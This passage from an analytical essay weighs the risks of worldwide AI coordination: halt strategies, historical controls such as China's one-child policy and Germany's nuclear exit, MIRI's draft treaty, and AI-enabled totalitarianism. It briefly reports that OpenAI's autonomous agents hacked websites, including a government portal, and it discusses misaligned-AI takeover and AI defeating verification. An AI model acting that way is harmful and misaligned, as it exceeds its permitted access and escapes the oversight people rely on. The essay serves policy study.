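Baum's view also changed. In 2015, in *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, he wrote that a stockpile reserved for asteroids and comets should not, at first glance, interfere with disarmament, and that it deserved serious consideration. The same article recommends better detection systems. Earlier detection looks like a risk-superior option because it would give people more time, leaving fewer collisions that only a nuclear explosive could prevent. An analysis that only compared having nuclear explosives with not having them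 would have missed this option.

### How two supporters of a halt rated the alternatives

Baum's summary also mentions global government, which could improve cooperation but also increase the risk of totalitarianism. The closest AI equivalent to his comparison is a table in which Barnett and Scher rate four strategies.

Under a Halt, countries jointly stop dangerous AI development. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Light-Touch means private development with little regulation, much as in May 2025, when the paper came out. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them.

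| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The Halt does at least as well as every other strategy in every column, so anyone who accepts the ratings can prefer it without deciding how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. The Halt and Light-Touch both get "Mid" for lock-in, so the ratings give no reason to think a Halt would make lock-in more likely than leaving AI companies mostly alone. But the labels don't specify probabilities, so "Mid" could mean 5% in one row and 20% in another. That difference could hide a substantial opened risk.

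The size of that risk is unclear from the text around the table. Barnett and Scher write that preparing for a coordinated Halt carries "relatively little risk of authoritarian control", and they expect collective enforcement to make it safer than a halt that one country imposes after winning the AI race. Yet when they discuss a long moratorium, they call centralized control of computing "a major risk of authoritarian control". Both statements could be right if the safeguards work, but how to design them is one of their open questions.

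The table also has no column for failed attempts, so its ratings bear on l and h but give no value for s or f. A separate list of the Halt's disadvantages includes "Difficult to implement", slow AI benefits and being "not a complete strategy". The table also lacks columns for permanent stagnation and for several of the challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, such as the treatment of digital minds and the division of resources in space, though a bad outcome in either of those two could count as lock-in.

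Barnett and Scher say that they favour the Halt and that the ratings are their own analysis. They list their assumptions, including that alignment is hard, that defensive technology will often be insufficient, and that a Halt is feasible. Someone who thought alignment was easy would lower the "High" ratings for loss of control, and the Halt would lose much of its advantage. The "Mid" for lock-in deserves somewhat more trust than the three "Low" ratings, because it counts against the strategy they prefer. A better test would have supporters of all four strategies separately give numerical ratings to the same detailed descriptions, and include the risk of trying and failing.

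## Harms caused by past attempts to control large risks

Listing the routes a defeater opens shows how it could cause a catastrophe, but not how likely it is to do so. Nobody has yet brought about a common-mode defeater for AI, so the closest evidence about h comes from earlier attempts to control other large risks. Several of those attempts did enormous harm, but the harm counts against them only if it would not have happened anyway, and it resembles a permanent catastrophe only if nobody can correct it.

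### Population control in China and India

In the late 1970s, China's leaders feared that a population close to one billion would hold back economic growth. In 1980 they introduced the one-child policy, which limited most couples to a single child. Enforcement peaked in 1983. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that doctors performed 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilizations and 17.8 million insertions of contraceptive coils that year. These totals include operations that people wanted, so the number of forced operations was lower.

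Greenhalgh (2003) traces the core ideas of China's one-child policy to Western science, especially the work of the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). That book used a computer model of world population, resources and pollution to argue that continued growth would lead to collapse. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh describes how Song Jian, a leading Chinese missile scientist, "boldly and arbitrarily" modified this work and persuaded the leadership that one child for all was the only way out. Song's group claimed that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less. His computers and political connections helped him dominate debates among professional demographers.

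It is unclear how much Song's model influenced the one-child policy. Whyte and colleagues write that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978, and that Song's projections gave it a scientific-sounding justification after 1979. The model may have made politicians more committed to a choice they already favoured.

Most of the fall in China's births would have happened without the one-child policy. Fertility had already dropped from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, and that drop made up at least 70% of the total decline up to 2015. Coercion also drove much of this earlier fall, through a 1970s campaign that limited urban families to two children and rural families to three. Some forced operations would therefore have continued without the one-child policy. But Whyte and colleagues credit economic development with most of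 the decline after 1980, and point out that China's East Asian neighbours reached very low fertility with voluntary programmes.

Chinese officials nevertheless claimed that the policy had prevented 400 million births. The figure was based on a study that extended the 1950 to 1970 trend in birth rates in a straight line to 1998, and found 338 million fewer births since 1970 than the trend predicted. Officials later moved the starting date to 1980 and raised the total. By 1998 the projected birth rate was 29% above the average of 16 countries that had started from similar rates and had no compulsory programme. In effect, the officials had overestimated r, the risk without the control. Anyone who extrapolates AI risk assuming that nobody would respond to it without a defeater makes the same mistake.

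China's government relaxed its one-child limit in most rural areas in 1984, generally allowing a second child if the first was a girl, but did not abandon the limit until the end of 2015. The country still has a rapidly ageing population and a distorted ratio of men to women.

India's government also feared population growth. During the Emergency of June 1975 to March 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, officials used incentives, threats and sometimes violence to meet sterilization targets. In 1976–77 they sterilized about 8.3 million people, including 6.2 million men, compared with about 1.5 million men the year before. The government's report recorded 1,778 complaints of deaths. The increase of 4.7 million vasectomies is a rough measure of the campaign's effect, though some of those men may have been willing.

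Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi in March 1977, partly because of the sterilization campaign, and later governments emphasized voluntary methods. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* blames the campaign for lasting harm to the country's family planning program.

India ended its forced sterilization campaign within two years, while China kept its one-child policy for 35. Indians could vote, which may explain part of the difference, but the Chinese state also had far more control over daily life, with birth planning workers in every village and urban workplace. The comparison suggests that elections help to correct harmful attempts to control a risk, but it doesn't show how much they help.

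### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

In the early 1950s, the United States feared the spread of nuclear weapons. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed the Atoms for Peace programme, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they promised to use it peacefully. Canada gave India a research reactor called CIRUS. The United States agreed in 1956 to provide heavy water for it, and India pledged to use the water for peaceful purposes. In 1974, India broke the spirit of that pledge by setting off a nuclear explosion. Schneider (1974) recalled the pledge that day in a State Department cable headed *Indian Nuclear Explosion*.

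On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) show that control was weak. The safeguards on the reactor and the heavy water were lax. American officials had warned India in 1970 that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, and Canada's prime minister had also warned it. But nuclear proliferation was a low priority for the White House, and American intelligence reporting on the subject fell off in the 20 months before the test. When Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment as a punishment, the Soviet Union supplied them instead.

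Scholars disagree about whether India is typical. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists increased the odds. Some of the causation could run the other way, since a government that wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help.

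*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, nor, among countries that did pursue them, significantly more likely to succeed. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, so this kind of test could miss a moderate effect. Miller's findings are also compatible with Fuhrmann's, because Miller counts only programmes to generate electricity, while Fuhrmann counts many kinds of assistance. India's plutonium, for example, came from a research reactor rather than a power plant.

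Miller accepts that nuclear energy programmes make weapons technically easier to build but argues that they also create political obstacles. Foreign intelligence agencies watch reactors closely, and a country that depends on imported nuclear technology has more to lose from sanctions. Governments created many of these obstacles because they feared that civilian programmes would spread weapons, so Miller calls this fear at least partly "a self-defeating prophecy". The same could happen with AI defeaters. If people foresee an opened route and guard it, h will be lower than an analysis of the unguarded route suggests.

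India had capable scientists and might eventually have built a suitable reactor by itself, so the help may only have brought the test forward. After 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules. That made it harder for other countries to do the same, but India kept its capability and tested weapons again in 1998.

### A treaty without inspectors, and a war that ignored them

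The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but doesn't provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

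Most of this harm was a leak, because the Soviet Union already had biological weapons before the treaty and would probably have kept them without it. The treaty opened a new route only to the extent that it made matters worse, perhaps by making Western governments less watchful or by making cheating more attractive once other countries had disarmed. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme, but an attempt to add inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001.

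The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes that they believed Saddam Hussein was hiding. United Nations inspectors had returned the previous November and had found no stockpiles, but the coalition attacked before they finished. In 2004 the American team that searched the country after the invasion concluded that the stockpiles did not exist. Counts of documented civilian deaths exceed 100,000, and some household surveys put excess deaths at several hundred thousand.

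Not all of those deaths can be attributed to non-proliferation, because the American government had other motives for the war and Saddam's rule might have ended violently anyway. Still, most of the killing followed the invasion and the collapse of order that came after. The mistake about the weapons became known within two years, too late to undo the war.

The National Security Archive compares US intelligence on Iraq with US intelligence on India before its 1974 nuclear test. Agencies did not look hard for an Indian test when the White House had little interest in India's nuclear plans, but the White House's preoccupation with Iraq encouraged them to pick out evidence of weapons there. A body that enforces a halt on AI could make either error, missing a forbidden project or attacking a country over one that doesn't exist.

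### Germany's nuclear exit

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations by 2022. The government wanted to prevent a similar accident and avoid producing more nuclear waste. Eight of the seventeen reactors closed almost immediately.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used a machine-learning model trained on power market data to predict how much each power plant would have generated with and without the nuclear closures. Coal replaced most of the nuclear power, along with gas and imports. They estimated that pollution from the extra fuel burned caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They put the total cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion came from those deaths.

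We can be more confident that there was harm than about how large it was. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, gave a mortality cost of $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths a year at the same value per life. It counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant and left out some pollutants, so the researchers preferred the higher figure of 1,100 deaths. But in the version they published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues put the total social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, well below the original estimate, so 1,100 deaths may be too high.

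The calculation compares the closures with a Germany that kept its reactors, so these deaths are additional to those that would have happened anyway. One objection is that the exit also encouraged investment in wind and solar power. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for this, the cost of the air pollution deaths fell only from $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion.

They valued the avoided accident risk and waste at $0.2 billion a year. At their original cost estimate, Germany's nuclear exit would break even only if the chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in Germany over 21 years were about one in three. At the bottom of their revised range, the chance would still have to be roughly one in ten. They cite research that puts the chance of at least one such accident somewhere in the world at 50% every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over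 21 years was about 1% at most.

Germany did not reverse its nuclear phase-out, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschenes reports that 81% of residents supported the exit in a 2015 survey. He suggests that people vividly remembered Chernobyl but couldn't easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. The harm from air pollution will shrink as Germany burns less coal, but the deaths it has already caused can't be undone. The case shows that free elections and independent researchers aren't always enough to get a harmful policy reversed, because voters may not notice the harm or may think it worth accepting.

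### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Other attempts to control large risks went much better. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The campaign did some harm. The vaccine occasionally killed people, some vaccinators in South Asia used force, and in 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham and killed a medical photographer. Some of the vaccine deaths would have happened without the campaign, because countries were already vaccinating. All these harms were tiny compared with the deaths prevented.

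Eradicating smallpox also created the risk of a new disaster. Immunity declined once countries stopped vaccinating, which made smallpox more dangerous as a weapon, and the Soviet programme prepared it for that use. Nobody is known to have released it. After 2001, the United States and several other governments rebuilt their vaccine stocks, which reduced the danger but did not remove it.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Industry replaced many of these chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but can trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. CFCs trap even more heat, so the treaty still slowed global warming overall, but the switch to HFCs reduced that benefit.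 In 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to cut HFCs too.

In 2018 scientists detected a serious violation of the Montreal Protocol when they found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Anyone with suitable instruments can measure these gases in the atmosphere, so no government could have hidden the violation by refusing to admit inspectors.

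### Why some harms were corrected

Correction was not always quick, even when the control worked well. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs came 29 years after the Montreal Protocol, and China's one-child limit lasted 35 years. Many HFCs leave the atmosphere within a few decades, so a late correction still prevents most of the damage. A late correction could not undo a sterilization or bring back the people who died in Iraq. Assessing an AI defeater therefore means asking both whether somebody would eventually notice a mistake and how much would be beyond repair by then.

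Verification helped when it constrained the enforcers as well as everyone else. Outsiders could check compliance with the ozone treaty, but nobody could properly check Soviet compliance with the biological weapons ban. In Iraq the inspectors were doing their job, but the countries with the armies could ignore them. AI agreements would need technical methods to detect forbidden work, but those methods would not settle who could stop an enforcer from acting on a false alarm.

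A control is also likely to do less harm if people can leave it or end it. Indian voters could remove the government behind the sterilization campaign in 1977, but Chinese couples had no such option in 1983. With weapons, however, letting countries leave can defeat the purpose of the control. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. If countries can easily leave an AI halt, it is less likely to become a tyranny but more likely to leak, so lowering h this way may raise l.

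Independent critics can supply evidence, as the atmospheric scientists did. China's demographers might have done the same if Song's group had not had so much more influence. But Germany kept its policy despite having independent critics, so criticism changes policy only if someone with power has a reason to act on it.

Rival states had mixed effects on these harms. China's neighbours showed that fertility could fall without compulsion, and American pressure made it harder for other countries to turn civilian reactors into weapons programmes. But the Soviet Union's rivalry with the West helped India escape the consequences of its 1974 nuclear test.

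### What history implies for h

None of these eight controls caused a global catastrophe. If they were a random sample of controls as dangerous as an AI defeater, that record would be evidence against a very high h. If h were 31%, the chance of eight cases without a catastrophe would be only 5%, so a 95% confidence limit would rule out anything higher. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of catastrophes and two to the number of cases, which gives an estimate of one in ten.

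The 10% estimate is worth very little because the eight cases are not a random sample. Five or six are famous because they went wrong, and two because they went well. Adding 92 uneventful regulations, such as speed limits and food standards, would lower the estimate to about 1%. The record also cannot include the worst possible case, a control that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to make the estimate.

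The bigger problem is that most of these controls could not have caused a global catastrophe, however badly they failed. China's birth planners had no power over other countries, and Germany's energy ministry could not have made its mistakes permanent. The fact that these controls did not cause a global catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about an institution that could cause one.

Splitting h into two probabilities is more informative. The first is the probability that a control does serious unintended harm, and the second is the probability that this harm becomes both global and permanent. If the first is 50%, raising the second from 2% to 20% raises h from 1% to 10%. The cases show that the first probability is not negligible, but they can't be used to calculate a frequency because of how they were chosen. They provide no direct estimate of the second.

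The historical record is therefore consistent with any h from well below 1% to about 30%, and it doesn't rule out a higher value for a defeater with unusually dangerous powers. Anyone who puts h below 1% or above 30% needs to argue from the defeater's design. Showing from the record alone that h is below 1%, at 95% confidence, would take about 300 comparable cases without a catastrophe. The record doesn't establish a value above 30% either, since none of these controls, even the cruellest, caused a lasting worldwide disaster.

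None of the enforcers had advanced AI. China needed birth planning workers in every village, and the Soviet programme needed scientists, one of whom defected. Many corrections depended on people like these refusing orders, revealing secrets or voting a government out. If AI could do their work and watch for dissent, an estimate of h based on the historical record would be too low. AI could also help inspectors notice mistakes and compare policies much sooner, which would lower h.

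## How worldwide AI coordination could lead to surveillance and tyranny

The historical record leaves h so uncertain that we have to estimate it for worldwide coordination mostly from how the coordination is designed. Critics most fear that coordination could open a route to catastrophe through *capture*, in which people take over the body that enforces a ban and use its powers of surveillance and coercion for their own ends.

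### Bostrom's case for policing the world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument for accepting such powers. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a world where anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people.

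Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People and governments also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, a lower bar than existential catastrophe. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

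In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom finds most remedies inadequate. Stopping all technological development would mean permanent stagnation, which is itself an existential catastrophe. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from them by only 5% or 10%, because very few people would need to use a sufficiently destructive technology. The general protection he finds combines extremely effective preventive policing within states with strong global governance between them.

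To show what such policing could involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year this would cost less than 1% of world output. (At market exchange rates it would have been slightly more than 1% in 2019.)

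Global governance is necessary because somebody could build the weapon in even one country that refused to watch its citizens. Bostrom compares a state that refused out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. Global governance would leave no free country outside the system.

Bostrom says little about these dangers, which he considers well known. He says a world order under one government would have a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or an interest group captured that government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. If governments built the surveillance system but kept it on standby, the result would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch it on.

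He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a more dangerous system that governments would otherwise build in a crisis. Waiting for a visible threat could leave only hours or days to act. He adds that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. But he does not say whether stronger surveillance and global governance are desirable overall.

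Whether an early system is safer depends on how likely the crisis is. Suppose a system built in a crisis has a 20% chance of ending in tyranny, and one designed carefully beforehand has a 5% chance. If the chance of a crisis is 40%, waiting carries an 8% risk and building early carries 5%. If the chance of a crisis is below 25%, waiting is safer. This comparison assumes that the early system's safeguards survive the crisis. If frightened governments would remove them, the early system's risk in a crisis could also rise to 20%. Building early would then carry an 11% risk in the first example and would always be worse than waiting.

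### How better algorithms widen the surveillance

Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could start with large data centres, because training the most capable systems takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that come from a few factories.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI set out a draft treaty based on this idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would ban most training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations), slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Anybody could own up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Those chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so illegal training on them would be possible but very slow.

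Better algorithms would make these limits less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, keeping the same protection would mean shrinking the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year and a fifth of one after four, roughly the power of a high-end gaming graphics card. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable.

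They therefore want the treaty to restrict research too, by forbidding work on much more efficient training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would check on these people through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. This would be far less intrusive overall than watching billions of computers, but it would burden the researchers heavily, because they would lose the freedom to investigate and publish some ideas.

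The research ban might also fail suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind modern language models cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. After another such discovery, governments would have to accept a higher risk of a leak or extend surveillance to much smaller machines.

Enforcing a treaty would also require more monitoring if somebody had already trained a system that was dangerous to use. The draft treaty concentrates on training, and Scher and colleagues say controlling use would be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing systems weren't obviously capable enough to make much difference to the creation of superintelligence. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, from November 2026, reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had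 hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A treaty signed now would probably need to cover some uses of existing systems, so it would be more intrusive than the 2025 draft from the start.

### The powers in MIRI's draft treaty

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could adopt new measures only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate the monitoring, and either Council member could veto its decisions. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities.

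The table lists the powers most open to abuse. The abuses are inferences from the draft's text.

| Power | Purpose | Possible abuse | Limit in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a register of large chip clusters | Find secret projects | Choose targets for an attack on a rival | Less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites |
| Read training code and data | Detect forbidden methods | Steal trade secrets or personal data | Logged access, and inspectors can't take data away |
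| Approve training runs | Block dangerous systems | Deny AI to competitors or political opponents | No approval needed below 10²² FLOP |
| Switch off chips remotely | Stop suspected violations | Cripple a country's economy | The Council controls the switch |
| Change the limits in an emergency | Respond to a sudden advance | Ban harmless research | Changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them |
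| Monitor AI researchers | Detect banned research | Intimidate critics of the government | Only research that advances superintelligence or weakens verification is banned |

The treaty's definition of superintelligence is also open to abuse. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would presume that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits was aimed at superintelligence. This strict presumption makes sense if a single violation could kill everyone, but it would also let a captured inspectorate treat an unlicensed medical project as an attempt to build AI that could destroy humanity.

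The mutual veto is a strong safeguard against capture by one superpower, but it protects the American and Chinese governments much better than anyone else. Other countries would have no veto unless the Council admitted them, so Washington and Beijing could agree to ration computing for the rest of the world. The veto also wouldn't protect citizens from their own government. National police and intelligence agencies would do much of the work of finding chips and watching researchers. Chinese inspectors in Texas would look for illegal training runs but have no mandate to defend Americans' civil liberties. Either government could also keep restrictions in place after the danger had passed by vetoing a higher limit.

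Capturing the technical body would not be enough to rule the world, because the body would have no army and would rely on member states to punish violators. A government, or a faction within one, could more plausibly exploit the treaty because it already has police and soldiers. The treaty would give it a list of the people who could build a competing system and a legal reason to gather the country's AI chips in a few known places. It could use existing AI on the permitted chips for policing and censorship while keeping those chips from its opponents. If both Council members did this, there might be no outside state with comparable AI left to resist them.

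Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but argue that the risk of authoritarianism is far greater on the current path, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They are right to compare the treaty with what would happen without it. But a few people can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve alignment. If so, r consists mainly of the risk of AI takeover, and human tyranny is a smaller part. The treaty could then be worthwhile even if it increased the risk of human tyranny, because it would reduce the risk of extinction. Their claim about authoritarianism is more convincing to someone who expects alignment to succeed, but that person also has less reason to fear extinction without the treaty.

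### The critics and the safeguards

The investor Peter Thiel made a religious version of the case against world government in private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025. He argued that the Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety. The argument also works without the theology, because people who would never accept a world dictator might grant the same powers to somebody who promised to prevent extinction. The ruler would never have to give those powers back, since nobody could prove that the danger had passed.

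Splitting authority between rivals partly guards against tyranny, since no single person or government would hold all the powers under the MIRI draft. Bostrom suggests another safeguard, *structured transparency*, in which a surveillance system operates only if several independent parties consent, and each official sees only the information they legitimately need. For AI chips, a monitoring device might confirm that a data centre had done no illegal training without revealing its code or data.

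The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes ideal verification as proving that a country is following the rules while keeping its most important secrets secure. The initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) explores how this might work for five families of agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. With several layers, inspectors don't have to depend on any one method, but each layer needs its own protection against abuse.

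Much of this technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip mechanisms able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, or the chips would have to stay off. Advanced AI could also help people cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification that resists highly capable AI adversaries may be very difficult to build.

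Even if it worked perfectly, structured transparency would limit what someone who captured the coordination system could learn more than what they could do, because they could shut down a data centre without seeing its private data. Requiring several parties to consent would help only if the parties were independent because, as with Sagan's guards, adding people gives no protection if they are working together.

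In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) objected to an indefinite pause. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so authorities would need increasingly tight control to maintain it. He thought this might eventually require something like a world government with extensive surveillance. A research ban would slow those improvements, but it would be another form of control.

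Expiry dates could make a treaty's powers easier to end. In the MIRI draft, either superpower could block a relaxation of the limits. If the powers instead lapsed unless both governments renewed them, either could end them by refusing. But governments often renew emergency powers. The US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date could also increase the risk of a leak, because countries could prepare to resume dangerous work the day the treaty ended. It might be safer for powers over people, such as monitoring researchers, to expire sooner than the limits on large training runs, although cheating would then be harder to detect.

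In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor question whether such drastic measures are necessary. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, which gives institutions time to adapt. They think that trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands would be hard to enforce, concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening its defences against cyberattacks. If they are right, r is low and h is high. With the earlier illustrative values for l and h, even successful coordination carries a 14.5% risk, so anyone who puts r below 14.5% should reject coordination.

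A narrow mandate would lower h. The MIRI draft allows people to keep using existing AI services and makes exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. But a narrow mandate doesn't show that r is high enough to justify a treaty. On that question, Scher and colleagues reply that resilience is insufficient because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour attackers. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may strike before then. The disagreement over tyranny is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is.

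### Talks between the United States and China

Neither the US nor China is close to accepting inspections. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these measures would require either country to count its chips or admit inspectors to its data centres.

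Competition also limits what the United States and China can agree on. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that Washington stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology days before the meeting, which produced no major breakthrough. Trump also opposed global AI regulation while in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

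There is currently no worldwide AI inspectorate for anyone to capture. If a disaster suddenly persuaded both governments to halt AI development, they would have to improvise one, perhaps years before the technology for less intrusive verification was ready.

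## How likely and how lasting AI-enabled totalitarianism would be

If somebody captured an AI inspectorate, people might still take the power back. Capture becomes an existential catastrophe only if it leads to *stable totalitarianism*, total political control that covers most of the world and lasts for centuries or longer. Scoring worldwide coordination therefore requires estimating both the chance of capture and the chance that nobody reverses it. An analyst can then compare the combined probability with the risk from misaligned AI, the main danger that coordination would remove.

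Totalitarian governments have been destructive but have not lasted. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He thinks the rulers needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. The Nazis ruled for 12 years, the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population, for about four, and the Soviet Communist Party for 74.

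In extracts from the chapter posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. If they were bound to be short-lived, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk, but if the world was lucky, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

### What ended past regimes, and what AI could change

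*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to some combination of outside rivals, internal resistance and succession problems. AI could make all three less of a threat to such regimes.

Other countries defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in war. A state with much better AI than anyone else might be able to conquer its rivals, or threaten them into obeying, and then watch for any country that began to catch up. It would need a very large lead, because a weaker country with nuclear weapons could still threaten to retaliate.

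Internal resistance comes from crowds in the street, rival factions and soldiers who refuse orders. AI surveillance could identify organisers before they had a movement, better lie detection could expose disloyal officials, and autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers. But new technology helps rebels too. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours page, gives the internet and encrypted messages as examples. He thinks the balance might hold or even shift towards freedom, but sees a credible chance that it shifts towards control.

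A totalitarian regime may not outlast its dictator, because his heirs may not want to continue it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. A dictator with advanced AI could order it to pursue his goals after his death, and use error-correcting software and many copies to stop those goals from drifting.

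That plan works only if the AI reliably obeys the dictator after his death, so someone who thinks alignment is very hard should give less weight to permanent dictatorship and more to a takeover by misaligned AI.

A regime can sometimes survive all three pressures without advanced AI. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, despite bordering a much richer and freer South Korea. But the family governs less than 1% of the world's people and has had a powerful protector in China, so its survival is weak evidence about whether anyone could keep control of the whole world.

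### Caplan's case against world government

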